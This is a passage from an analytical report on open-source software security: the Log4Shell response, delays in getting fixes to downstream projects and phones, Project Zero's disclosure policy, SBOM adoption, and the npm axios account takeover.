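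Free tools also need upkeep. Amazon Web Services disclosed in its notice *CVE-2026-85656* (2026) that the tool itself had a flaw that might let an attacker run commands.

Some vendors were also reluctant to discuss the incident afterwards. Nine of the 78 organisations and panels on the Board's list did not reply or declined to take part, including Apple, Palo Alto Networks and VMware. Attackers had been targeting VMware's Horizon servers since January 2022.

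The companies and agencies that ran Log4j had the hardest job, and many were badly prepared for it. The few that already knew what software they ran responded best. None of the SBOM users the Board spoke to had found vulnerable copies through their SBOMs. Four releases in less than three weeks made the job harder, because a company that had just tested one upgrade had to start on the next.

One US cabinet department spent 33,000 hours protecting its own networks from Log4Shell, about 16 years of full-time work for one person. Across all organisations, the response delayed other work, including repairs to other flaws, and contributed to burnout among security staff. A specialist review in 2013 would surely have cost far less than that department's response, but no single user had a reason to pay for one, as with any freely shared fix.

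It is hard to say what the response prevented. The Board learned of no significant attacks on critical infrastructure and found less exploitation than many experts had predicted, but many organisations did not record attacks, and nobody collected the reports in one place. According to IBM, Iranian attackers did break into an unpatched VMware Horizon server, install software to mine cryptocurrency and steal credentials.

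Counts of attack attempts can also be too high, because security companies scan for the same flaw. In one week of August 2026, about three fifths of the traffic tagged as Log4Shell exploitation in GreyNoise's *At The Edge Clear* (2026) came from a commercial scanning service.

### What governments contributed

CISA issued an alert on December 10 and opened a public list of affected products three days later. The researcher Kevin Beaumont and the Dutch national cyber security centre helped set up the list, and many others added products to it. Organisations told the Board that they valued CISA's guidance, although several had first heard of the flaw on Twitter. They also said that the amount of advice from all sides soon overwhelmed them.

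Governments also used compulsion. On December 17 CISA gave federal civilian agencies two weeks to deal with Log4j. In January 2022 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, warned companies that it would "use its full legal authority" against those that failed to take reasonable steps. The Board reports anecdotal evidence that the warning prompted many companies to act. If so, some users who appeared to act out of goodwill were acting out of fear of prosecution or lawsuits.

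The US government was both an adviser on Log4j and a large user of it, and as a user it was no better prepared than many companies. It had no central inventory of the software its agencies ran. The Board recommended that agencies let their technical staff work on the open-source projects they depend on, as part of their normal duties. Kamp agrees and would extend the advice to any organisation that uses free software.

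### China's reporting rule and Alibaba

Under Chinese regulations published in July 2021, a company must report flaws in its network products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. Alibaba's products included Log4j, so the Board thought the rule would have applied. The ministry told the Board that Alibaba reported the flaw on December 13, 19 days after the engineer wrote to Apache and 17 days after the deadline.

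Chinese and Western media reported in late December that the ministry had suspended Alibaba from a partnership for sharing information on security threats because the company had reported the flaw too slowly. When the Board asked about this, an attaché at the Chinese embassy in Washington read out a statement that Alibaba's discovery was "worthy of recognition" and refused to answer follow-up questions. The Board confirmed when Alibaba reported the flaw, but could not verify why the ministry had imposed any sanction.

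Kamp describes the rule as stricter than the Board does. He writes that a finder may tell nobody else until the ministry gives permission. If he is right, the engineer's email to Apache was illegal. The Board concluded that the regulations do not seem to stop a finder from telling the maker who must write the fix, though they do restrict public disclosure during "major national events".

Even as the Board read it, the rule could give the Chinese government early knowledge of unfixed flaws, which its hackers might use. The Board examined classified and public evidence and found no sign that this had happened with Log4Shell, or that China, Iran, North Korea or Russia had used the flaw before December 9. Robert Silvers, the Board's chair, told reporters much the same, according to CyberScoop's *DHS Cyber Safety Review Board found no evidence China knew of Log4j*. The attempts of December 1 and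 2 resemble the engineer's test code but remain otherwise unexplained.

The Board also feared that the reported punishment would discourage other Chinese researchers from contacting foreign software makers. That is plausible, but the Board offered no data on whether reports from China had fallen.

### Vulnerable copies five years later

The Board called Log4j an "endemic vulnerability" and predicted that vulnerable copies would remain in use for a decade or longer. The download figures so far are consistent with that.

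The newest count comes from Sonatype, the security company that runs Maven Central. It covers downloads of log4j-core, the part of Log4j that contained the flaw. About 2.49 million of almost 24.3 million downloads (10.3 percent), apparently over one month, were vulnerable versions (Woollacott, 2026, *One-in-ten log4j-core downloads are still vulnerable*). For 2026 as a whole, the share was nearly 12 percent.

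When the flaw became public, more than 99 percent of log4j-core downloads were vulnerable. The share was still close to half in January 2022, according to IT Pro's *Nearly half of all Log4j downloads remain critically vulnerable*. Sonatype's *Log4j in 2025* (2025) reports that 13 percent of 299,643,258 downloads in 2025, or about 39 million, were vulnerable. Sonatype later raised that count to 42 million. IT Pro's *A concerning number of Log4j downloads are still vulnerable four years on* reports that the 2025 share ranged from 8 to 29 percent among ten large countries, with India's the highest.

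The decline has therefore slowed to one or two percentage points a year. At that rate, vulnerable downloads would end between about 2031 and 2037, though this is a crude projection.

These figures are shares of downloads. DFRLab's *Driving Software Recalls* (2023) reported that as many as 30 percent of "users" still had vulnerable versions a year after disclosure, but the underlying study had counted downloads. One company's automated build system may download the same old file hundreds of times, while another company may store a single copy and run it on thousands of servers. Sonatype is better placed than anyone else to count downloads, but it also has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells tools for finding vulnerable components.

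Nobody has a comparable count of running copies, but individual break-ins prove that some are still in use. Antipov (2026) reported in October, in *Пятилетняя дыра открыла хакеру доступ к серверам с 6,8 миллиона документов*, that an attacker had used the five-year-old vulnerability to reach servers with 6.8 million documents. Investigators had not found signs of mass copying.

### What one incident can prove

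Log4Shell showed that volunteers can produce an urgent fix, but that a free and prompt fix is not always enough to protect users.

Log4Shell does not show how often either side cooperates. The Board considers it one of the most serious software flaws in history, and people worked through weekends and holidays to deal with it. Most flaws get far less effort, so the response probably shows cooperation near its best. The Board also had only 90 days and did not reach some sectors, such as makers of medical devices and home networking equipment, where updates may be harder.

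Log4Shell also cannot show what would have happened if one party had behaved differently. An embargo might have protected more users, or details of the vulnerability might have leaked within a day.

Java4Shell offers a limited comparison. In November 2026 the security company Calif disclosed this critical flaw, which it had found with AI in OpenJDK, the open-source version of Java. An attacker could trigger it with a short string of letters. Oracle, which leads Java's development, released a patch the same week (Otto, 2026, *A vulnpocalypse bug worthy of attention*). Unlike in 2021, users had an official fix when they heard the news, and it came from a large company with paid staff.

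Two days after Java4Shell was disclosed, attackers were already trying to exploit it, and Cisco, Red Hat and other vendors were still working on their own fixes. Kovacs (2026), in *Java4Shell Exploitation Attempts Begin as Vendors Rush Out Advisories*, found no confirmed successful attacks at that point.

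## Do warnings and fixes reach the products that contain the code?

Open-source maintainers usually release a fix before the flaw becomes public, but the products that contain their code often take months to include the fix. Once someone has written a fix, five steps remain.

1. **Release.** The maintainer publishes a new version that contains the fix.
2. **Advisory.** The maintainer tells users that this version repairs a flaw, and which older versions have it.
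3. **CVE entry.** The maintainer or the finder requests an identifier. Databases that security tools read, such as GitHub's and the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), copy the entry.
4. **Downstream update.** Everyone who builds the component into a product moves to the new version, tests the product and ships it.
5. **Installation.** The user installs the update and may have to restart the device.

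The fourth step can take device makers a long time. *How to fix a bug in a fix* (Silvanovich, 2026) lists testing by staff and a small group of users, then review by partners, such as the mobile carriers that must accept some phone updates.

### Fixes without a warning

*A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (Hasan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) followed 832 flaws in 257 Java projects from the fix to its use in other projects. It classed 361 of the fixes (43 percent) as silent, meaning that the code change had no public link or discussion that pointed to a flaw. Some of those maintainers may still have warned particular users in private.

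Maintainers often leave out the warning on purpose. *Fixseeker* (2025), which presents a tool for finding silent fixes, reports that coordinated disclosure guidelines advise maintainers not to mention security when they publish the code change, to avoid alerting attackers. But users then have no reason to install the fixed version sooner than any other. Project Zero doubts that silence hides much, because it regards a public patch as usually equivalent to disclosure, whether or not the patch is labelled as a security fix.

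The 51 projects that fixed some flaws silently and others openly accounted for 59 percent of all the flaws and were also the busiest and most popular, so silent fixing does not separate careful projects from careless ones.

Fixing flaws openly seems to help a little. Among the updates that Hasan and colleagues could date, 22 percent of those for openly fixed flaws came before the NVD entry, compared with 11 percent for silently fixed ones.

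### Late and missing advisories

Hasan and colleagues could establish the full order of events for 593 flaws. For 487 (82 percent), the fixed version was out before the NVD entry. The other 106 were public before users had a fix to install, sometimes for more than four months. Even high-severity flaws in this group typically went about eight weeks without a fix.

The figures for npm are similar. *Original Sin of npm* (2026) found that maintainers had fixed 83.4 percent of flaws before publication and 9.7 percent afterwards, while 6.9 percent had no fix.

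Even a published advisory takes time to reach developers, because some tools wait for GitHub to review it. GitHub had reviewed 23,563 of the 288,604 advisories in a data set covering 2019 to 2025, according to *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026). *Characterizing and Modeling the GitHub Security Advisories Review Pipeline* (2026), which collected the data, measured the time from fix to review for advisories since June 2022. The median was about 2 days when the maintainer had written the advisory on GitHub and 28 days when it came from the NVD. Writing an advisory therefore helps and takes little effort, although part of the difference may arise because maintainers time their advisories to match the fix.

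Some flaws never get a CVE entry. *Investigating Vulnerability Disclosures in Open-Source Software Using Bug Bounty Reports* (2025) examined 250 reports of such flaws, made to programmes that pay people for finding them. In 70 percent, nobody gave a reason for the missing entry. In 13 percent, someone had asked for an entry and heard nothing back. In others, the maintainer considered the matter closed once a fix existed, and one wrote, "I don't deem it necessary to push out a CVE". Tools that look up components by CVE cannot warn about these flaws.

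Problems can start even earlier, when someone who finds a vulnerability does not know whom to tell. GitHub projects can publish reporting instructions in a SECURITY.md file, but earlier research cited in *An Empirical Study of Security-Policy Related Issues in Open Source Projects* (2025) put adoption at 7 percent.

Email is still the main way to report a security flaw in the 679 projects that *On Categorizing Open Source Software Security Vulnerability Reporting Mechanisms on GitHub* (2025) examined. Some people who find flaws post them publicly even where the maintainers ask for a private report, so attackers can read about them before anyone has started on a fix.

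### How long dependent projects take to update

Hasan and colleagues found dates for 1,677 updates in 742 dependent projects. About 20 percent of the projects updated within a week of the previous milestone (the fix, the release or the NVD entry). However, 85 percent of the updates came after the NVD entry, half of those more than 90 days later.

Most of the projects do not seem to have been reacting to the flaw, since only 12 of 171 sampled update requests mentioned it. Changes usually went in within days of a request, so most of the delay came before anyone proposed them.

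Automation made a large difference. GitHub's Dependabot can automatically open requests for security updates, which start only after an advisory exists, and for version updates, which start whenever any new version comes out.

| Dependabot setting when the project updated | Updates | Median days after release | Took more than 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sign of Dependabot | 993 | 110.6 | 53% |
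| Security updates | 542 | 73.2 | 47% |
| Version updates | 142 | 10.4 | 31% |

Projects that switch on version updates are probably more careful in other ways too, so the tool may not be the only reason they do better. Still, a project that installs every new version gets fixes without needing a warning, including silent fixes.

These delays are probably underestimates because they leave out projects that never updated. The 1,677 updates make up under 4 percent of the 44,450 cases in which a project depended on a vulnerable version. *Tracing Vulnerabilities in Maven* (2025) found a longer wait across far more cases. Direct dependents took a median of 151 days to adopt an available fix (46,536 cases). A smaller group of 3,313 cases, which probably had no fix to install when the flaw became public, took 249 days.

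### From the Linux kernel to a phone

Fixes go through more steps to reach phones. Linux developers fix a flaw in their main code and copy the fix into stable versions. Google merges those versions into Android's kernel and creates dated branches from it, and phone makers build their firmware on one of the branches. *Patch-to-PoC* (2026) reports that fixes often take dozens of days to pass from Linux to the systems built on it, and sometimes more than half a year when someone overlooks them.

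In *Aftershock*, Shehada and Qian (2026) traced 17 Linux flaws that they had shown an ordinary Android app could exploit. Where Google's monthly branches received a fix, it arrived a median of 21.5 days after Linux published it. Including branches that still lacked the fix, the median was at least 71 days. Fixes took a median of 181 days to reach the firmware of Google's Pixel 9 and Pixel 10 phones, based on only eight cases. Nine other cases were still unfixed after a median of at least 154 days.

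A phone can install every update and still miss a fix, because the dated kernel branches receive only selected changes. A branch with the fix for the flaw CVE-2026-31648 was available on July 1, 2026. The Pixel 10 was still on an older branch on September 15, after three firmware releases, two of which updated the kernel.

Only 3 of the 17 flaws had appeared in Android's security bulletins. Shehada and Qian suspect that unlisted fixes wait for the next routine change of branch. Once a suitable kernel was available, fixes for well-publicised flaws reached phones after a median of 96 days, compared with 161 for the rest. These medians come from only three and five cases, so they are weak evidence that publicity helps. The delay matters more now that attackers can automate their work. An AI agent needed a median of 14.3 hours to turn a public fix into a working attack.

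### Copied code and abandoned versions

When developers paste a component's code into their own project instead of declaring it as a dependency, security tools no longer track it. *File-Level Copying Is an Implicit Dependency in Open Source* (2026) cites a study that found 6,292 npm packages containing an undeclared copy of another package. Of these, 207 had flaws that npm's checking tool could not detect. Another study it cites found a median delay of 27 weeks before a fix spread between copies of a file. The original maintainer usually does not know that the copy exists, so the developer who copied the code has to watch for fixes.

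People also copy whole projects, which developers call forking. *Did You Forkget It?* (2025) searched forks of 7,162 projects for ones missing a known fix and found 1.7 million candidates. Maintainers confirmed nine serious flaws in forks that people actively used. The 1.7 million figure is a poor measure of danger because many of those forks are probably abandoned experiments. The nine confirmed flaws include only what the researchers could check by hand.

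Some older versions no longer have anyone to make the fix. Shehada and Qian counted 915 cases in which an Android kernel branch lacked one of their fixes, and in 833 of them Google had stopped supporting the branch. They did not count the phones that still run such branches. The user's only remedy may be to replace the product. In 2026 US officials ordered federal civilian agencies to remove routers and other network-edge devices that no longer receive updates, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site.

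### Announcing that a flaw exists

Project Zero's Reporting Transparency trial is meant to give downstream makers more time. Since July 2025, within about a week of each report, the team has published who received it, which product it concerns, the date, and when the deadline expires, but no technical details. A company that sees a notice about libheif, an image library, can check whether its products contain libheif, set aside engineers and ask the project when to expect a fix.

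Project Zero does not share its reports with other affected companies by default, and the public notice partly makes up for this. The team says private sharing has led to leaks, slower patches and inconsistent decisions about whom to include. The first six notices covered two flaws in Windows, one in a Dolby audio decoder and three in Google's own BigWave, according to The Record's *Google Project Zero to publicly announce bugs within a week*.

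Many open-source developers object that the notices put more pressure on volunteers, according to TechSpot's *FFmpeg thanks Google for the bug reporting*. FFmpeg is a free video library that many companies use. It's FOSS reports that its developers were angry with Google after an AI tool called Big Sleep found a flaw that affected the first 10 to 20 frames of a 1995 video game. Big Sleep's reports follow the same trial policy.

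Willis conceded that the notices may bring unwelcome attention to makers with no downstream customers, but argued that most makers Project Zero reports to do have them. This argument does not cover FFmpeg, which has many downstream users but few people to do the work. FFmpeg still had 90 days to fix a flaw under the trial, but the notices could bring it more emails like the one MetLife sent to Stenberg.

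Another objection is that the notices help attackers. Willis replied that a notice is "an alert, not a blueprint", and Project Zero argues that knowing a flaw exists is of little use to an attacker because any complex program has flaws. This is convincing for Linux, which takes in more than 200 code changes a day. In a small project with a few changes a week, an attacker who knows that a security fix is coming could probably spot it.

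InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack. If attacks follow fixes within hours, makers of downstream products have a greater need for early warning.

In *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2025) liked the added pressure on software makers but pointed out that a notice without a severity rating could cause needless panic, and that Google benefits when its team reduces confidence in competitors' products. However, three of the first six notices covered Google's own products.

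In November 2026 Project Zero stopped waiting 30 days after a fix to publish the details. If an upstream maker takes 83 days to fix a bug, downstream makers now have 7 days before publication instead of 30. If it takes 10 days, they have 80. Silvanovich explains that the wait gave a false sense of secrecy now that attackers learn so quickly from patches. From January 2028 the fix and the downstream update would both have to be finished within 30 days to come before publication. None of the eight Pixel fixes that Shehada and Qian timed arrived within 60 days of the Linux fix.

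### When was the first device protected?

Project Zero's tracker has a column for the date a fix first reached a known user's device. On November 3, 2026, the tracker included 57 fixed flaws, and for 46 of them (81 percent) that date was listed as "Unknown".

The 11 known dates all match the date of the fix. They are for flaws in Oracle's VirtualBox (five), Chrome's V8 engine (three), Microsoft Windows (two) and Apple software (one), and all of those companies can send updates straight to users. The column has no date for any of the ten flaws in Linux, FreeType and libheif, the four in Imagination's graphics chips or the ten in Samsung's software. "Unknown" means only that Project Zero has not recorded a date, so some devices may still have the fix.

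The Project Zero tracker for 2025 shows one clear gap between a fix and its arrival in a product. Samsung fixed a flaw in its image software on October 7, 2025, and the first phone known to have the fix, a Galaxy S24 Ultra, got it 21 days later. Other models may have waited longer. The tracker has almost no dates for when products received fixes, so Project Zero's trial of early notices cannot yet show whether they shorten the upstream patch gap.

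### How much of the delay is downstream?

Of the 1,430 updates that Java projects made after a flaw's entry appeared in the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), 1,293 (90 percent) concerned a flaw whose fixed version was already out by then. Any delay after that came entirely from the dependent projects. In the other 137 cases, dependent projects first had to wait for the upstream maintainers to release a fix.

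Silent fixes explain little of that delay, because the median late update came 88 days after the NVD entry made the flaw public. Clearer warnings would help the minority who act on them, but regular automatic updates would probably help more.

The pattern is similar for Android. A fix takes a median of about three weeks to reach a kernel branch that gets it and six months to reach a Pixel phone, though the two medians cover different sets of cases.

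Less is known about commercial components. In Project Zero's 2026 tracker, three suppliers (Adobe, Imagination and Samsung's chip division) took a median of 77 days across 15 fixes, compared with about 11 days for open-source projects. How long the suppliers' customers then take to ship the fixes is mostly unknown.

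## Do software projects publish lists of their components?

Few open-source projects publish a list of their components, known as a software bill of materials (SBOM). About 2 percent of Java packages released in the first eight months of 2024 came with one. In 2025, under 0.6 percent of popular GitHub projects kept one for security or legal purposes. Users can generate a rough list themselves, though, and most seem to do little with the lists they have.

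### A list of three components

Suppose a company sells a photo-album program called PhotoShelf. Its developers chose two components, and one of those depends on a third. The core of the SBOM for version 2.1 would look like this, though a real SBOM is a file meant for programs to read.

| Component | Version | Producer | Identifier | Needed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| image-tools | 4.2.0 | Pixel Project | pkg:npm/image-tools@4.2.0 | PhotoShelf |
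| web-login | 7.0.5 | Keyring Ltd | pkg:npm/web-login@7.0.5 | PhotoShelf |
| fast-zip | 1.3.1 | A volunteer | pkg:npm/fast-zip@1.3.1 | image-tools |

Suppose someone finds a flaw in every version of fast-zip before 1.3.4. A hospital runs PhotoShelf and 600 other products, and it has a software bill of materials (SBOM), a list of components, for each.

1. The hospital's software reads the public advisory, which names fast-zip and the affected versions.
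2. It searches the identifiers in all 601 SBOMs for fast-zip.
3. It compares version numbers. PhotoShelf contains 1.3.1, which is older than 1.3.4, so the software flags it.
4. The last column shows that fast-zip came in through image-tools. The hospital asks PhotoShelf's maker for an update and can disconnect the program while it waits.

The search fails if the list is wrong. If the fast-zip row is missing, the hospital will believe it is safe. If only the version is missing, someone has to check it by hand.

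Most SBOMs use one of two formats: SPDX, a Linux Foundation project that dates from 2010, or CycloneDX, which began as a prototype in 2017. In 2021 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) recommended seven minimum fields for an SBOM. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which replaced that list in July, lists 17 fields. Eight describe each component: its name, version, producer, identifiers, licence, place in the dependency tree, and a digital fingerprint with the method used to calculate it. The other nine describe the SBOM itself, including who made it, when, with which tool, and whether they worked from source code or the finished program.

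The 2021 version asked only for direct dependencies, so PhotoShelf's maker could have left out fast-zip. The new version asks for all dependencies, and it asks authors to distinguish information they don't know from information they are withholding. It is advice and creates no new duties. It doesn't include the extra fields that AI systems may need, which are left to separate guidance.

### Counting published lists

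Maven Central requires developers to supply source code and signatures with a Java package, but an SBOM is optional. Gamage, Gonzalez Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Software Bills of Materials in Maven Central*, sampled a tenth of the releases from each year up to August 2024. They found SBOMs with 7,290 of the 1,445,910 sampled releases, or 0.5 percent.

| Year | Sampled releases with an SBOM |
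|---|---|
| 2019 | 1 |
| 2020 | 7 |
| 2021 | 17 |
| 2022 | 1,384 |
| 2023 | 2,575 |
| 2024 (to August) | 3,306 |

The overall figure understates recent practice because the sample goes back to 2004, before either format existed. In 2024 the share was 1.9 percent (3,306 of 173,004). Counting releases also gives extra weight to projects that publish often, and the 7,290 releases come from only 2,733 packages. Gamage and colleagues identified SBOMs by file name, so they would have missed any with unusual names.

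In *Policy-Driven Software Bill of Materials on GitHub*, Novikov, Fucci and colleagues (2025) searched the source code and latest release of 26,823 repositories for software bills of materials (SBOMs). Nearly all the repositories were among the most popular in their programming language. After discarding SBOMs that were only test data, came from someone else's package, or stated only the project's own licence, they were left with 620 files in 152 repositories. About half of the files were in projects written in Go.

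This count may be too low, because the filter threw out files with words such as "package", "modules" or "lib" in their names, and some of those may have been genuine SBOMs. But 198 repositories were in the sample only because a code search had found SBOM-like text in them, so the share among popular projects alone could be lower.

The 620 SBOMs had an average quality score of 7.07 out of 10. The scoring tool mostly checks whether the expected fields are present and correctly formatted, so an SBOM that lists the wrong components could still score well. About 22 percent of the SBOMs had no licence information.

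In *Wild SBOMs*, Soeiro, Robert and Zacchiroli (2025) found a much larger collection of 78,612 different SBOM files in an archive of public source code. This count is harder to interpret because, unlike Novikov and colleagues, they did not separate working SBOMs from test data. They also point out that many projects may publish SBOMs outside the source code, where their search could not find them. The Maven Central study covers one such place, and SBOMs are rare there too.

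### Did the 2021 executive order cause the rise?

In May 2021 President Biden signed Executive Order 14028 on cybersecurity, which called for SBOMs from companies that sell software to the US government. The order also led to the attestation form that the Department of Energy sent to Stenberg. Gamage and colleagues credit the order with speeding up SBOM publication considerably. The timing is consistent with this, but they did not test other explanations.

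The order placed no duty on most people who publish on Maven Central, because they sell nothing to the government. It was also weakly binding on companies that do. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (Hamer, Morrison et al., 2026) reports on a July 2025 meeting of 12 staff from six US agencies. Vendors had told the agencies that they could not produce an SBOM, had sent partial ones, or had said that a product contained open-source code without naming any. Some vendors argued that agencies could not demand a full SBOM without a direct government requirement, and the staff agreed that the existing SBOM language was voluntary. One agency got results because it was a large customer.

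Some developers responded to a US government policy that didn't bind them. A developer with the username dongjoon-hyun proposed publishing software bills of materials (SBOMs) for Spark, a data-processing system run by the Apache Software Foundation, and linked to an article about why the government was mandating them. The same developer made the same case for Hadoop, another Apache project. A request in a third project, Apache Syncope's *Provide Software Bill Of Materials (SBOM)*, lists the formats the government accepted and proposes following "the other Apache projects". The Apache Software Foundation's planning page lists a White House theme and the Cyber Safety Review Board's report on Log4j as background.

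Apache Log4j's *Publish an SBOM with Log4j* proposes SBOMs to help users find out which versions of Log4j they have. On the mailing list of Apache Commons, a family of Java libraries, a volunteer named Matt J called SBOMs "a simple service" to users and said his employer would soon make them for its own customers.

Log4Shell is the rival explanation that is hardest to rule out. It became public in December 2021, seven months after the order and just before the count jumped from 17 to 1,384. Comparing 2021 with 2022 therefore can't separate any effect of Log4Shell from any effect of the order.

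Better tools probably helped, but they can't be the whole explanation. One plugin for Maven, the standard Java build tool, produced 96 percent of the SBOM files that Gamage and colleagues collected (13,527 of 14,071). A usable version was available by July 2020, but hardly anyone used it for the next year and a half.

The jump also represents fewer decisions than it seems to. All Apache Commons libraries take their common build settings from one shared file. A contributor, Steve Springett, proposed adding SBOMs there, and Apache Commons announced SBOM changes in version 54. After that, a library could start publishing SBOMs when its maintainers adopted the new settings, without anyone writing code for it. Across the whole 2024 sample, 320 organisations published SBOMs for 2,622 packages, or about eight packages each. The true average is higher, because the sample contains only a tenth of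 all releases.

Publishing a list of components, or SBOM, is easy once the tooling works, but setting it up takes some effort. According to Apache Hadoop's *cyclonedx maven plugin breaks builds on recent maven releases (3.9.0)*, the CycloneDX plugin, which generates SBOMs, stopped developers with a newer version of Maven from building Hadoop, so a maintainer removed it. dongjoon-hyun then tried again with a newer version of the plugin, and Apache now lists Hadoop's SBOM as published.

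The order probably contributed, mainly by giving a few energetic developers an argument to use in their own projects. The size of its effect is unknown because no study compares projects that government suppliers rely on with projects that they don't. Despite the order, Log4Shell and better tools, about 98 percent of the 2024 releases had no SBOM. Most of the releases that had one were examples of voluntary cooperation, since neither the order nor Maven Central required it.

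### Can users make their own lists?

A maintainer who doesn't publish an SBOM may still be willing to help. Anyone with a program's source code can run a tool that lists its components, and GitHub generates an SBOM on request for any public project whose owner has left dependency tracking on. A maintainer could therefore reasonably see little point in publishing another.

The quality of these automatic lists is uneven. *Beyond Compliance* (Bhuiyan, Besbes and colleagues, 2026) examined GitHub's SBOMs for 10,000 popular projects, 1,000 in each of ten programming languages. None met the 2021 US minimum, because GitHub never filled in the supplier's name. The omission matters little for finding flaws, since every direct dependency had a name and an identifier.

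Missing versions matter more, because when a component has no version, GitHub's tool also leaves out everything that component depends on. If the version of image-tools were missing from PhotoShelf's list, fast-zip would disappear from it too, and the hospital would wrongly conclude that PhotoShelf doesn't contain fast-zip. Every direct dependency had a version in 99 percent of the SBOMs for Swift projects, but in only 41 percent of those for Java and 30 percent of those for Python. The average Java project still had versions for 83 percent of its components, and the average Python project had them for 78 percent.

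Other tools are no better overall. GitHub's usually found more components than the three others Bhuiyan and colleagues tried, although a longer list isn't necessarily more accurate. *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (2026) compared 55,444 SBOMs that six tools made for 3,287 repositories. On average, the tools agreed on under 13 percent of packages, and they got at most 20 percent of the licences right. When the researchers repeated the exercise a year later, the tools' results also conflicted with those of their earlier versions. CISA now tells organisations that they "can expect SBOM data to be accurate", which is too optimistic, at least for lists that users generate from source code.

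Projects are better placed than outsiders to list their own components, because a tool that runs during the build can record the exact versions used. Apache's draft position is that projects should automatically generate software bills of materials (SBOMs) during the build and sign them with the same keys as the release. This would help most in Java and Python, where GitHub's lists have the largest gaps.

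Published SBOMs also contain mistakes. Gamage and colleagues compared the CycloneDX files with Maven Central's own dependency records and found that 82 percent had the right number of direct dependencies. Many of the rest were harmless mismatches in which the SBOM also counted the project's own modules. Others appeared to be real errors. One GlassFish package listed 231 dependencies where the registry showed none, and an Apache ORC SBOM listed version 2.2.0 of a Hadoop component where the registry had 3.3.4. Anyone checking that SBOM for a flaw fixed between those two versions would get a false alarm.

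For open-source code, the reply is mostly right. A missing SBOM is weak evidence about a maintainer's goodwill, though a good SBOM would save many users from doing the same work badly. The reply doesn't hold for commercial products, because customers usually have no source code to scan. One participant in the meeting that Hamer and colleagues describe had asked for a product's source code to make an SBOM from it, but most customers are in no position to ask for that. When a vendor refuses to supply an SBOM, the customer may have no other way to get a full one.

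### Do recipients use them?

There is little sign that recipients make much use of SBOMs, which may be one reason so few makers provide them. For *Establishing a Baseline of Software Supply Chain Security Task Adoption* (2025), Williams and Migues interviewed 61 people between 2022 and 2023 at nine companies that took supply chain security seriously. They scored each company on 73 tasks, from 0 (not started) to 1 (fully in place), with 0.25 for something like a single team's pilot.

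The nine companies averaged 0.19 for delivering SBOMs to customers and 0.03 for using SBOMs from suppliers. Scores went up in steps of 0.25, so an average of 0.03 means that one company had begun to experiment with supplier SBOMs and the other eight had not started. These companies were probably ahead of most others, since Williams and Migues chose them for their efforts in this area.

By contrast, in a 2022 Linux Foundation survey cited by Soeiro and colleagues, 20 percent of organisations said they produced SBOMs and 40 percent said they used them. Those organisations may have counted any use, whereas Williams and Migues usually asked several people at the same company and checked their answers against each other. Their figure seems more trustworthy, although nine companies is a small sample and the interviews are more than three years old. Most of the research reviewed in *Software Bill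 of Materials in Software Supply Chain Security* (2025) also found that SBOMs were not widely used. The Cyber Safety Review Board's interviews about Log4Shell suggest the same.

The agency staff who met in 2025 complained that an SBOM isn't useful until someone combines it with lists of known flaws, and that different tools produced different SBOMs for the same software. Each SBOM also usually described a single component, while the agencies run systems made of many. Still, one participant had found that comparing SBOMs showed which components had changed in a new version of a product, so staff did not have to analyse the whole product again.

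False alarms are also a problem. PhotoShelf might contain the flawed version of fast-zip but never run the faulty part. Makers can say so in a separate statement known as VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange), which would save the hospital an urgent call. According to the participants, few makers issue these statements unless a customer tells them to. The participants also said that sharing information about flaws can expose a company to lawsuits, citing the US Securities and Exchange Commission's case against SolarWinds, a software company that had suffered a major supply chain attack.

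One participant expected SBOMs to embarrass companies into replacing outdated components. Like disclosure deadlines, SBOMs would then pressure companies through publicity, but only if customers read them.

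## Do maintainers adopt secure publishing when it is optional?

Few maintainers adopt secure publishing when it is optional. Two years after npm first offered two-factor login, fewer than a tenth of its maintainers used it. On registries where signing was optional, maintainers signed at most 2.5 percent of what they published. Both figures are far higher where a registry or platform requires the practice. Good tools have also helped, mostly when they are secure by default. Attackers have recently found ways around both.

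### From one stolen account to every user

Axios, a JavaScript library that programs use to fetch data over the web, has roughly 100 million downloads a week, according to United Nations University's *When Trust Becomes a Weapon*. On March 31, 2026, an attacker took over its lead maintainer's npm account.

1. The attacker set up a fake Slack workspace and a Teams meeting, and got malware onto the maintainer's PC. Openwall (2026) has the maintainer's own account of this.
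2. With the npm credentials from that PC, the attacker logged in and changed the account's email address.
3. The attacker published two new versions of axios. Each brought in an extra package that ran the attacker's program during installation.
4. For just under three hours, npm supplied those versions to any project whose settings accept the newest compatible release.

Many of those projects had axios only as an indirect dependency. A 2019 study cited by Aqua Security found that the average npm package implicitly trusts 39 maintainers, so an attacker can target any of 39 accounts. The campaign also targeted maintainers of Lodash, dotenv and Express, according to the newsletter Adventures in Nodeland.

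Three protections each block part of this route. Two-factor login (2FA) stops a thief who has only a password, because the maintainer must also enter a code from an app or touch a security key, a small device that proves who is logging in. Codes are weaker than security keys. In July 2025, attackers built a fake PyPI site that passed each victim's password and code straight on to the real site. The attack failed against security keys because a key responds only to the site where its owner registered it.

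Two-factor login also doesn't stop an attacker who steals a project's token, a long password that lets programs log in without the second factor. Registries allow tokens because many projects publish from a build server, which can't tap a security key.

When maintainers sign releases, they use a private key that never goes to the registry, so someone who steals only the account cannot produce a valid signature. This protects only users who check signatures. On npm, the registry signs every package, which guards against later tampering but doesn't prove who uploaded the file.

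Trusted publishing lets maintainers release packages without a stored token. The maintainer registers one build workflow, a script that runs on a service such as GitHub Actions, and the registry gives that workflow a short-lived credential for each release. GitHub, which owns npm, introduced trusted publishing there in July 2025 (GitHub, 2025). The workflow can also attach an attestation that records where and how it built the package. These measures don't help if an attacker controls the workflow, and they help little against an attacker who controls the maintainer's account, who can then change the settings.

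### Signing on four registries

Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues (2024), in *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries*, came closest to an experiment on what makes maintainers adopt such protections. They examined about 475,000 packages with at least five versions between 2015 and 2023, on registries with different approaches to signing. They call the study a quasi-experiment because maintainers were not randomly assigned to registries.

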